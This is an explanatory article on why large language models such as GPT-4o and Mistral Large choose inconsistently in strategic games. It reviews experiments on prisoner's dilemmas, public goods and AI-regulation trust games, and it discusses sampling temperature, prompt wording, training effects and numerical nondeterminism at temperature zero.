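# Why large language models behave inconsistently in strategic games: randomness, wording and training

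## Strategic games, language models and what inconsistency means

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It can therefore answer questions, follow instructions and, if someone describes a game to it, pick a move. Economists and computer scientists now run the same experiments on these models that they have long run on people. The GPT models of the American company OpenAI often choose differently from the models of the French company Mistral AI in the same game, and one model may choose differently when the experimenter runs the game again or rewrites the instructions. This is hard to explain partly because the word "inconsistent" covers several different things.

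### The games

Most of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, and Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, both use the standard payoffs, with your own points first in each cell:

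| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns you 5 points and cooperating earns you 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns you 1 and cooperating earns you nothing. Defecting earns more either way, so two players who both reason like this get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Other numbers in the same order also make a prisoner's dilemma, though they can change how tempting it is to defect. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) uses 10, 8, 5 and 0. People do not follow the theory very closely. Affonso cites meta-analyses in which about 37 per cent of human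 choices are cooperative in the one-shot game, where the players meet only once. This share of cooperative choices, called the cooperation rate, is also the main measure used for models.

In a repeated game the same players meet for many rounds and can see what happened before, so a player can punish defection later. Whether this threat encourages cooperation depends on whether the players know when the game ends. Suppose both know that there are ten rounds. In round ten there is no later round for punishment, so both should defect. But then nothing done in round nine can affect round ten, so both should defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument is called backward induction. Human players cooperate anyway, and Affonso puts the rate at 10 to 20 per cent even in the final round.

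The argument only works if the players know which round is the last. The prompt in *The Memory Curse* (2026) instead gives a 99 per cent chance of another round after every round. Against an opponent who cooperates until you defect once and then defects forever (a strategy known as grim trigger), cooperating throughout earns an average of 3/(1 − δ) with the payoffs in the table, where δ is the chance of another round. Defecting now earns 5 at once and 1 in each later round, for an average of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well whenever δ is 1/2 or more, and at 99 per cent it earns 300 points, compared with 104 for defection. Cooperating therefore departs from textbook play in a ten-round game with an announced end, but may be excellent play in the 99 per cent game.

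The public goods game extends the conflict to a group. Each player decides how much of a private stock to put into a common pot, which grows and then pays out equally to everyone. In one of Affonso's versions, with four players, each token in the pot pays half a token to every player, so the group receives two tokens for each one contributed, but the contributor loses half a token.

### From a game to a prompt

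A language model keeps no memory between requests, so it cannot play a game of several rounds by itself. It needs ordinary code to build each prompt (the text sent to the model), read the answer and keep track of the state of the game. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness.

Akata and colleagues set out a method that Affonso also follows. A program describes the payoff table in sentences, adds a record of the earlier rounds, and then asks the model to choose. When both players have answered, the program adds their moves and scores to the record and sends the longer prompt for the next round. The options usually have neutral names such as J and F, since the words "cooperate" and "defect" might sway a model by themselves. Affonso also draws a new pair of letters for each trial and shuffles the order of the options every round.

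Other experimenters build the prompt differently.

- *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the options blue and yellow, and lowers the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 5 points to 4.
- *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) names the game outright and counts in years of prison, with a reminder that fewer years are better.
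- Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, describe two people under arrest in separate cells, and ask for the choice and nothing else. *The Memory Curse* asks for brief reasoning first.
- *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports a pilot with several prompts, from which the researchers kept the one that gave the most consistent play.

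Keeping only the prompt that gives the most consistent results reduces noise in a tournament, but it also hides the sensitivity to wording that researchers may want to measure. These set-ups also differ in payoffs, labels and story, so a difference in cooperation rates between them cannot be attributed to the model alone.

### From a prompt to a move

A model reads the prompt and gives a raw score, called a logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The softmax formula turns those scores into probabilities:

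$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is the sampling temperature, which the experimenter sets. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. A low temperature exaggerates the gaps between the logits, so the token with the highest logit is drawn more often. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the top token every time.

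Suppose that J means cooperate, that J's logit is one point above F's, and that no other token has any real chance. At temperature 1.0 the model cooperates in about 73 runs out of 100, and at 0.3 in about 97. Proverbio and colleagues ran each model at its provider's recommended temperature, which was 1.0 for GPT-4 and 0.3 for Mistral Large. At those temperatures, two models with identical logits would have differed quite a lot in how consistently they chose the same move. The researchers also ran Meta's Llama 3.1 with top-p set to 0.6, which limits the draw to the most probable tokens, added one by one until their combined probability reaches 60 per cent. In the J and F example, J alone exceeds 60 per cent, so F would never be drawn.

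Many experiments ask for more than one token. The probability of a whole answer is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written:

$$p(t_1,\dots,t_K \mid c) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(t_k \mid c, t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

where $c$ is the prompt and $t_1$ to $t_K$ are the tokens of the answer. Akata and colleagues avoid most of this by asking for a single token at temperature 0. Affonso uses temperature 1.0 and collects the reasoning that models write before they choose. There, chance can enter well before the move: one run may happen to open with a remark about trust and another with a remark about dominant strategies, and each opening makes a different ending more likely.

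### Training and guardrails

The logits depend on the prompt and on the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that training adjusts and normally stay fixed during play. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token across a vast amount of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents fluently but has had no training in following instructions. Post-training covers all later training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, the model produces answers, people or a scoring model judge which are better, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes much of the feedback from a model that applies written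 principles. Training can affect how a model plays a prisoner's dilemma even if it never includes one. Rewarding considerate answers might plausibly raise the logit of a cooperative move, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

Guardrails are measures that keep outputs acceptable, and they act in different places. Refusal training is part of post-training and changes the model's weights. Standing instructions, usually called a system prompt, are text that the developer or operator places before the user's request. Outside filters are separate programs that check the model's inputs or outputs. Affonso used no system prompt, so the experiment excludes such instructions but still includes the effects of refusal training.

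### Five meanings of inconsistency

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveys six years of research and finds no agreed definition of consistency; some definitions in use contradict each other. For strategic games, it helps to ask what changed between two inconsistent choices.

Sometimes a model cooperates once and defects once when given the same prompt twice with the same settings. Researchers measure this variation by running the same setup many times. Proverbio and colleagues ran every configuration ten times, and *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* used 20 random seeds for each pairing of players. Novikova and colleagues warn that sampling at high temperature can inflate inconsistency, because it makes the model produce tokens it would normally avoid.

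A model's choices can also differ across paraphrases, which change the wording but keep the rules, payoffs and setting the same. Ye and colleagues give clear examples, such as a player description written once as prose and once as bullet points, or equivalent instructions in a different order. Translation is a less clear case because a language may bring its own associations, even when the content is meant to be the same. Proverbio and colleagues ran the same games in five languages and measured the variation between languages separately from the variation between identical runs.

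A framing changes the story around the game but not the payoffs. Ye and colleagues, for example, rewrote their instructions in moral terms and in terms of risk, and Akata and colleagues tried cover stories. A paraphrase changes nothing that any player could have a reason to care about, so a different choice is a defect. A framing might give a player a reason to choose differently. Someone who cooperates with a friend and defects against a business rival, for the same money, is not obviously confused. Ye and colleagues draw a related distinction between changes to the substance of a set-up and changes to its presentation, but it is not quite the same one, since a moralised description of an unchanged payoff table could arguably count as a change to either.

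A model's moves can also vary across the rounds of one game, but much of this variation is not inconsistency. In experiments by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 began by cooperating, but after its opponent defected once, it defected for the rest of the game, even though the opponent had gone back to cooperating. It was consistently following the rule of cooperating until the other side defects. Similarly, a player that copies its opponent's last move (tit-for-tat) may switch every round and still be perfectly predictable. To detect inconsistency, it is more useful to compare choices made after the same history of play.

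The last meaning of inconsistency is disagreement between models. In Affonso's data, cooperation rates range from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent across models. Strictly speaking, two models that disagree are no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. The disagreement becomes a practical problem when someone replaces one model with another and expects the same behaviour.

Deliberate randomness should also be distinguished from inconsistency. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses to an attentive opponent. The equilibrium is a mixed strategy, in which each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities, here half and half. A model that varied from run to run in this game would be playing well. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) separates the decision to randomise from the ability to produce random choices,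 and finds that the decision itself is neither consistent nor robust across the five models it tests. Randomising is not justified in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because defection scores higher whatever the other player does and mixing in some cooperation only lowers the expected score. In the repeated game, however, a player may sensibly forgive an occasional defection at random to escape a run of mutual punishment.

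### Three explanations

*How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024) was already testing sampling randomness, temperature and prompt wording as separate factors. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, compared GPT-4o with Mistral Large in a three-player game between users, developers and regulators. They suggested randomness, differing sensitivity to payoffs and biases from training data as possible reasons for what they saw, and described their interpretations as hypotheses still to be tested. The explanations now in play come down to these:

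- Randomness: a model has a probability of cooperating and no settled choice, so much of the variation is the luck of the draw.
- Wording and framing: differences in how experimenters present a game shift the logits, and the choices with them.
- Training: each developer's data and methods give its models a disposition, a tendency to choose in a certain way that persists across runs, wordings and games.

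These explanations can all be partly true at once, since they concern different parts of one calculation. Suppose training leaves a model's logit for cooperation half a point above its logit for defection, and adding a business story to the prompt lowers the cooperation logit by one point. At temperature 1.0, the model cooperates in about 62 per cent of runs without the story and 38 per cent with it, and identical runs often produce different choices. At temperature 0, it always cooperates without the story and never with it. With the same weights and prompts, an experimenter using temperature 1.0 would see a noisy model with a modest sensitivity to framing, while one using temperature 0 would see no noise and a complete reversal.

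## How GPT, Mistral and other models differ in the same games

Several experiments have tested a GPT model and a Mistral model in the same game with the same instructions. The two models behaved differently, but not in a consistent direction. The regulation game from the previous section is the clearest example.

### The regulation game

Buscemi and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Mistral Large a game with three roles. A user decides whether to trust and adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to comply with safety rules, and a regulator decides whether to enforce them. Adoption gives the developer and the regulator 4 points each. A safe system gives the user 4 points, while an unsafe one gives the user −0.4 in one version of the game and 0.8 in a milder version. The developer loses 0.5 points by complying, and the regulator loses either 0.5 or 5 by enforcing. A regulator that catches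 a developer breaking the rules fines it 1.5 points, loses 0.5 points in doing so, and receives a government bonus, *b*, which the researchers varied.

They also varied what trust means. With unconditional trust, the user simply adopts the system. With conditional trust, the regulator's reputation is public and the user adopts only if the regulator enforces the rules. With cheap enforcement and a harmful unsafe system, a user who trusts produces these payoffs, in the order user, developer, regulator:

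| Developer and regulator | Unconditional trust | Conditional trust |
|---|---|---|
| Complies, enforces | 4, 3.5, 3.5 | 4, 3.5, 3.5 |
| Complies, lenient | 4, 3.5, 4 | 0, −0.5, 0 |
| Breaks rules, enforces | −0.4, 2.5, 3 + *b* | −0.4, 2.5, 3 + *b* |
| Breaks rules, lenient | −0.4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |

A user who refuses to trust always gets 0. The developer and regulator then earn nothing either, and lose whatever they spent on complying or enforcing.

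Conditional trust changes the regulator's incentives. Under unconditional trust, a regulator facing a compliant developer gets a payoff of 4 for being lenient and 3.5 for enforcing, so the combination of trust, compliance and enforcement is not stable. Under conditional trust, leniency gets 0, and that combination becomes a Nash equilibrium if the cost of enforcement is low enough. At a cost of 5, an enforcing regulator gets −1 and does better by being lenient. Distrust and defection by everyone is an equilibrium under conditional trust at either cost.

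### How the two models reversed

One model played all three roles in each game, with a separate prompt for each role, no personalities and no messages between players. This is what usually happened:

| Condition | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| One round, unconditional trust, cheap enforcement | Mostly distrust, with some full cooperation | Much the same as GPT-4o |
| One round, unconditional trust, costly enforcement | Distrust | Trust, compliance and enforcement |
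| One round, conditional trust | Mostly trust and compliance | Distrust and defection |
| Ten rounds | A mixture, with cooperation falling over time | Mostly trust and compliance |

In the one-round game, letting users condition their trust on the regulator's reputation made GPT-4o more trusting and Mistral Large less so. Game theory favours trust when enforcement is low-cost and distrust when it is costly. GPT-4o mostly leaned towards trust at both costs and Mistral Large towards distrust at both, so neither model's main answer changed with the cost of enforcement, the change that matters most to the regulator. The two models' opposite shifts are therefore not good evidence that GPT-4o understood the new incentives and Mistral Large did not.

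The comparison reversed over ten rounds of play. GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while its users showed little trust throughout. In the Mistral Large games, trust and cooperation dipped at first and recovered after a few rounds. Since all the players in a game were copies of one model reading the same record, a bad start could make later rounds worse, and a fairly large gap by round ten might have started small. The experiment included no mixed groups, so it can't show how a GPT-4o user would treat a Mistral Large regulator.

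Buscemi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is generally more optimistic than Mistral Large. This matches their results for the one-round game with conditional trust, but not for the one-round game with costly enforcement and unconditional trust or for the ten-round games. They also write that both models withhold trust in repeated games when trust is conditional, which is hard to reconcile with their results for Mistral Large.

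The researchers then assigned personalities to one player at a time: a risk-averse or risk-taking user, an aggressive or cooperative developer, or a lenient or strict regulator. They tested this only in the one-round game with conditional trust, low enforcement costs and a harmful unsafe system. The two models behaved much more similarly, mainly because GPT-4o moved towards the distrust that Mistral Large had already shown. GPT-4o still produced somewhat more trust, especially when the regulator had a personality. The researchers suggest that fixing personalities could make results more repeatable, although one set of payoffs is weak evidence for a general rule.

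The researchers did not test their explanations for the gap, which include randomness and training bias. Their most specific suggestion is that GPT-4o may blend the payoffs with patterns from its training data, such as surveys in which people trust AI only partly. This does not easily explain GPT-4o's behaviour, because the same training data would have to produce distrust in one version of the game and trust in another. An advantage of using this game as a test is that the models are less likely to have learned an answer to it, because it is not a standard textbook example.

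### FAIRGAME and the prisoner's dilemma

*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) describes the software behind the regulation game. An experimenter supplies a template of the game's text, with gaps in it, and a configuration file that lists the payoffs, rounds, languages, personalities and model. Each round, the program fills the gaps with the current payoffs and the record of play. The experimenter can therefore change the model without changing the prompt.

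In February 2025 the researchers used FAIRGAME to run ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They stated the payoffs as penalties. In the standard version, two cooperators lose 2 points each and two defectors lose 6 each. If only one player defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 10. A harsh version raised the penalty for mutual cooperation to 5 and for mutual defection to 8. A mild version kept the penalty for mutual cooperation at 2 but raised the one for mutual defection to 8. The prompts told every player to be either cooperative or selfish. With five languages and ten repeats of each game, the models made 72,000 decisions in total.

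All four models defected more in the harsh version and less in the mild one, as theory suggests for repeated games. But their behavior changed in different ways over the ten rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B became more cooperative. Mistral Large stayed about level in the standard and harsh versions and became much more cooperative in the mild one. GPT-4o became more cooperative in the harsh version and less cooperative in the other two. Stopping the mild game after three rounds would therefore give a different gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large than playing all ten.

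Announcing the number of rounds led Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to cooperate more, which is the opposite of what backward induction predicts. It affected Mistral Large less.

The researchers also tested the models on the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players prefer different options but both do badly unless they choose the same one. The ranking was different again, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinating well from the start and almost perfectly by the end. GPT-4o reached moderate coordination, Mistral Large did worse, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Llama was the most stable model in the prisoner's dilemma, so a model's stability in one game is weak evidence that it will do well in another.

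The researchers scored each model on its sensitivity to payoffs and its internal variability, which they describe as the spread of outcomes when the same scenario runs several times. Mistral Large had the highest internal variability in the prisoner's dilemma, which is surprising because it ran at a lower temperature than GPT-4o. But the variability formula takes the variance of the whole set of results, which would also include differences between languages and personalities, so the score may not isolate randomness.

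In *FAIRGAME*, GPT-4o was the model most sensitive to payoffs. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports nearly the opposite for a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before answering. Over 50 simulated sessions, GPT-4o cooperated at very high rates both when it moved first and when it answered a cooperative move, and changing the payoffs made little difference. The two findings can both be right, since the games and prompts differ, but they clearly don't support a general claim that GPT-4o responds to incentives. The papers may also have tested different models, since the sequential experiment specifies a GPT-4o version from August 2024, while *FAIRGAME* refers to GPT-4o in its text but lists "gpt-4", an older model, in its table of settings.

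To find out where the models' cooperation comes from, Buscemi and colleagues rewrote the prisoner's dilemma as a story about plane-crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together, with starvation in place of penalty points. Cooperation stayed high, but when asked, the models recognised the story as a prisoner's dilemma. The result could therefore reflect either a general tendency to cooperate or knowledge of the game.

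### Higher stakes, larger groups and strategy labels

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues extended FAIRGAME in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (December 2025). They first multiplied every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10, which changes the stakes but not the best choice. They ran 40 games per setting with GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

GPT-4o defected more as the numbers in the payoff table got smaller, while Mistral Large defected more as they got larger, so the gap between the two models depends partly on the scale of the payoffs. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern. In Vietnamese at the smallest scale, the researchers think it may have misread the task and tried to maximise its penalties. Any of these cooperation rates could be misleading for the same reason, because a model that misunderstands the scoring can look selfish or generous by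 accident.

The extension also added a public goods game with three players, who each keep 10 points or put them into a pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divides it equally. Contributors get back about 3.7, 6.7 or 9.7 of their own 10 points, so they always lose points by contributing, but only about 0.3 at the highest multiplier. All three models contributed more as the multiplier rose, and their contributions generally fell over the ten rounds. When prompted to be selfish, GPT-4o never contributed, Mistral Large contributed about 1 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 2 per cent. With cooperative prompts, GPT-4o's contributions varied greatly with the language of the prompt, while Mistral Large's hardly changed.

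Players with the same cooperation rate can play very differently, so Huynh and colleagues also tried to identify their strategies. They generated artificial games played by four known strategies, sometimes with 5 per cent of moves altered at random, and trained classifiers to recognise them. The best classifier, a neural network for sequences, was about 94 per cent accurate on the noisy games. They then ran it on FAIRGAME records and kept only cases in which it assigned each player a single strategy with more than 90 per cent probability.

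Win-stay, lose-shift is the one strategy here that has not come up before. A player repeats its last move if that move earned one of the two better payoffs, and otherwise switches. These were the shares for the first-listed player in each game:

| Strategy | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 26.4% | 26.1% |
| Tit-for-tat | about 29% | 29.9% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 34.1% | 24.3% |
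| Always defect | 10.2% | 19.7% |

(The tit-for-tat figure for GPT-4o is the remainder after subtracting the other three.) Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common labels were "always cooperate" (31.7 per cent) and "win-stay, lose-shift" (29.6 per cent). Llama 3.1 405B had the strongest single preference, with 46.5 per cent for "win-stay, lose-shift".

GPT-4o and Mistral Large are quite alike on these numbers, except that Mistral Large received the always-defect label about twice as often. The labels can be ambiguous, however. If both players cooperate for all ten rounds, always cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift all fit perfectly, because they differ only in how they respond to a defection. Huynh and colleagues added every label that fits the moves, which avoids an arbitrary choice but can't show what a model would have done after a defection. An always-defect label may also mean only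 that a player followed an instruction to be selfish.

The paper's conclusion describes Llama 3.1 405B as frequently defaulting to always defect, but win-stay, lose-shift is clearly its most common strategy in the results. The shares above also cover only first-listed players, who defected more than second-listed players according to the appendix. The shares are probably more useful as a rough picture of each model's tendencies than as a measurement of them.

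### Smaller open models

Researchers can run smaller open models on their own machines, which removes some of the uncertainty about versions. In *M-CARE*, Jeong (2026) had pairs of identical models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round there was an 85 per cent chance of another, which is high enough to make cooperation a good strategy.

Mistral 7B cooperated with a copy of itself in every round of ten matches, as did EXAONE 3.5 8B. Two copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B both cooperated in only 52.8 per cent of rounds. Just one copy defected in 35.8 per cent, and both did in 11.3 per cent. The three models are similar in size, so size does not explain the difference.

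The contrast is large, but ten matches is a small sample. Each round had an 85 per cent chance of being followed by another, so a match lasts under seven rounds on average, and Llama's percentages are consistent with a total of only 53 rounds. Because neither copy of Mistral 7B ever defected, the matches also don't show how it responds to betrayal. Jeong says the causes of the difference remain unclear and proposes comparing models before and after post-training.

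### Comparisons with people

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) avoided the problem of self-play by giving every model the same kind of opponent, a program that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They ran each 100-round game 100 times and used quiz questions to check that the models could read the rules and the record of play. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more cooperative than people usually are, and readily forgave opponents that defected less than 30 per cent of the time. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated.

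Llama 2 and Llama 3, one generation apart from the same company, played very differently. Llama 3 arguably played better, because a random opponent doesn't respond to a player's moves, so forgiving it earns no future cooperation and defecting always scores more.

The more recent *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* compared five small open models with data from an earlier experiment on people. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and players either kept the same partner or changed partners between rounds. People cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing ones. This makes sense, since people have less reason to build trust with someone they won't meet again.

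The models did not reproduce this drop. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated 100 per cent of the time in both conditions, and Gemma 7B's cooperation rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini MoE cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one, with Phi's rate rising from 28 to 50 per cent. The prompt had told the models to act as human decision-makers with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, but this evidently did not make them respond as people do.

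Qwen's steady cooperation also scored well, earning 300 points in each condition, while people averaged about 212 with fixed partners and 157 with changing ones. But Qwen was playing another copy of Qwen, and a player who always cooperates would do terribly against one who always defects. The researchers did not repeat each condition across independent runs, which they leave to future work, so small differences such as Gemma's five points could easily be noise. They did not test any GPT or Mistral models.

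### Model version, game and prompt

Whether Mistral is more cooperative than GPT depends on the model versions, the game and the prompt. For example, GPT-4o cooperated at very high rates when it moved first in the sequential prisoner's dilemma, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated in only 1.5 per cent of its decisions in Affonso's 25-model comparison.

Even with the game held fixed, the answer can depend on how much of the past the prompt includes. *The Memory Curse* varied this for Mistral 7B and for GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI:

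| Past rounds in the prompt | Mistral 7B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.7% | 47.4% | 42.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 36.2% | 100% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 23.4% | 100% |

With no history of past rounds, Mistral 7B is well ahead of both GPT models. With one past round, there is practically no difference between them. With ten, Mistral 7B is 72 points ahead of the smaller GPT model and slightly behind the larger one. An experimenter who tested only one combination of history length and GPT model could therefore find Mistral 7B ahead, level or behind.

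A model may cooperate more often without having weighed the game. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, a smaller Mistral model, both almost always cooperated in the ordinary repeated game. When the researchers reversed the rewards, GPT-4o defected 35 per cent of the time if the prompt asked for reasoning first and 70 per cent if it did not. Mistral-Nemo defected 15 per cent of the time with reasoning and never without it. In its written reasoning, Mistral-Nemo still treated cooperation as the best strategy without examining the new rewards, so its higher cooperation rate seems to come from a habit that the rewards barely affected.

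## The view that the differences are mostly randomness

The reversals between GPT-4o and Mistral Large may be largely due to chance. Experiments take small samples of a model's choices, and small samples often differ by a lot. On this view, much of the disagreement between GPT and Mistral models would disappear if someone ran the same games a few hundred more times.

### How far apart two identical models can score

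Suppose that two models are identical and that each cooperates half the time. An experimenter runs each of them ten times. In 26 per cent of such comparisons, the two cooperation rates will differ by 30 points or more. To check this, let X and Y be the numbers of runs in which the two models cooperate, and add X to the 10 − Y runs in which the second model defects. The total behaves like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin, and a gap of at least three runs means at most 7 heads or at least 13:

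$$P(|X-Y|\ge 3)=2\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{20}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{20}\approx 0.26$$

Ten runs is not an unusually small number in this field. Proverbio and colleagues ran every configuration ten times, and Jeong's comparison of small open models used ten matches each. A large gap is more likely to appear by chance when an experimenter compares the models in several conditions. With six separate conditions, two identical models have an 84 per cent chance of showing a gap of 30 points or more in at least one, and either model is equally likely to come out ahead each time. The results could look a lot like the reversals between GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

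More runs solve this problem, although slowly. If both models cooperate with probability $p$ and each runs $n$ times, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the gap that chance alone produces) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When $p$ is one half, the standard error of the gap is 22 percentage points with ten runs each and 3.5 points with 400 runs each. A 30-point gap after 400 runs each would be more than eight standard errors, which almost never happens by chance.

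The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but in a repeated game each choice responds to earlier ones. A player that always repeats its opening move, for example, provides no more information in ten rounds than in one. Thousands of decisions can therefore come from far fewer independent games, and the number of games is the relevant sample size.

### How small errors grow in a repeated game

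Randomness can also have large effects when each choice is nearly certain. Suppose both players use grim trigger, defecting forever after the other's first defection, but each of them defects by accident in 2 per cent of its choices. A ten-round game has 20 choices, so the chance of at least one accident is

$$1-0.98^{20}\approx 0.33$$

Suppose the accident happens in the first round. With the standard payoffs, the player who defected by accident gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. In round two the other player retaliates while the first, who has not yet seen the other defect, cooperates, so the retaliating player gets 5 points and the first gets nothing. Both then defect for the remaining eight rounds. Each player finishes with 13 points, and the cooperation rate is 10 per cent. Without the accident, each would have finished with 30 points, with a cooperation rate of 100 per cent.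 Someone who saw one game of each type could easily conclude that one pair of players was friendly and the other hostile.

This strategy is plausible, since GPT-4 played much like this in the experiments by Akata and colleagues. But the damage comes from the strategy as well as the noise, because the same accident would do very little harm if both players forgave a single defection.

The example also shows how randomness could produce a gap that more runs would not remove. A 2 per cent error rate at temperature 1.0 means that the logit for cooperation is about 3.9 points above the logit for defection. At temperature 0.3, the same logits would produce an error about once in 430,000 choices, or in roughly one game in 21,500. Proverbio and colleagues used these temperatures for GPT-4 and Mistral Large. Even if two models had identical weights, cooperation would therefore break down in a third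 of games at the first setting and almost never at the second.

This is probably the best argument that randomness explains lasting differences between models. But it does not fit the actual pair very well, since Mistral Large was more variable in *FAIRGAME* despite its lower temperature.

### Why temperature zero does not remove chance

A model's answers to the same prompt often vary even at temperature zero, a setting that should make them identical. This makes setting the temperature to zero a less straightforward test of the randomness view than it looks.

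Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which they are added can change the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Every logit depends on a huge number of such sums.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical post from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argued that the order of the sums changes between identical requests mainly because servers process requests from different users in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. An identical batch would give an identical result, but a user can't control who else is sending requests. A common explanation is that graphics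 chips do many calculations in parallel, which finish in an unpredictable order, but the post argued that this is not the main cause.

The company's researchers gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 gave it as New York City. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of the sums no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers came out the same. The rewritten calculations are slower, and in a separate speed test the better version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted the same method. Many experimenters fix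 the random seed, but this is not a substitute. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls the random draw between tokens and does nothing about numerical differences in the probabilities themselves.

In a game that asks for a single letter, the effect is larger when the model is more evenly split between the options. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts 50 times alongside different batches of other questions and recorded the token probabilities. The logits changed by similar amounts regardless of the token's probability, but the probabilities changed noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9. This follows from the softmax formula. If a disturbance raises the logit for cooperating by 0.1 relative to the other option, a 50 per cent chance of cooperating becomes 52.5 per cent, while a 99 per cent chance becomes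 99.1 per cent.

Fu and colleagues found much the same pattern in models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, on four types of chip, and in Google models ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. This is evidence against the idea that numerical noise explains the differences between companies' models, because the noise would affect them all about equally. However, the models tested were small enough to run on one chip, and commercial models spread over many chips may vary more.

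Long answers are much more likely to vary between runs, because a single changed token early on can lead to a different argument. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Across these set-ups, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points for a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, and under 2 points for two models that do not write out long reasoning. In one example, the two leading tokens had probabilities of 49.75 and 43.91 per cent in one run and were almost exactly tied in another, with the order reversed. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 removed nearly all of the variation. Because short answers vary less, a game experiment that asks only for a letter should be more repeatable than one that collects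 reasoning first.

Other measurements also show that temperature zero reduces variation without eliminating it. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), about 24 per cent of GPT-4o mini's outputs to an exactly repeated prompt were distinct at temperature zero, compared with 99 per cent at 0.7. Many of those differences may be only in phrasing, which would not matter in a game. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) is more relevant because it counted differences in the answer itself, in this case which lines of a program contain the bug. Over 13 runs at temperature zero, GPT-4.1 mini gave more than one answer in 42 per cent of cases on one set of programs and in 71 per cent on another. Finding bugs is a far more open-ended task than choosing between J and F, so these figures are probably too high for a simple game.

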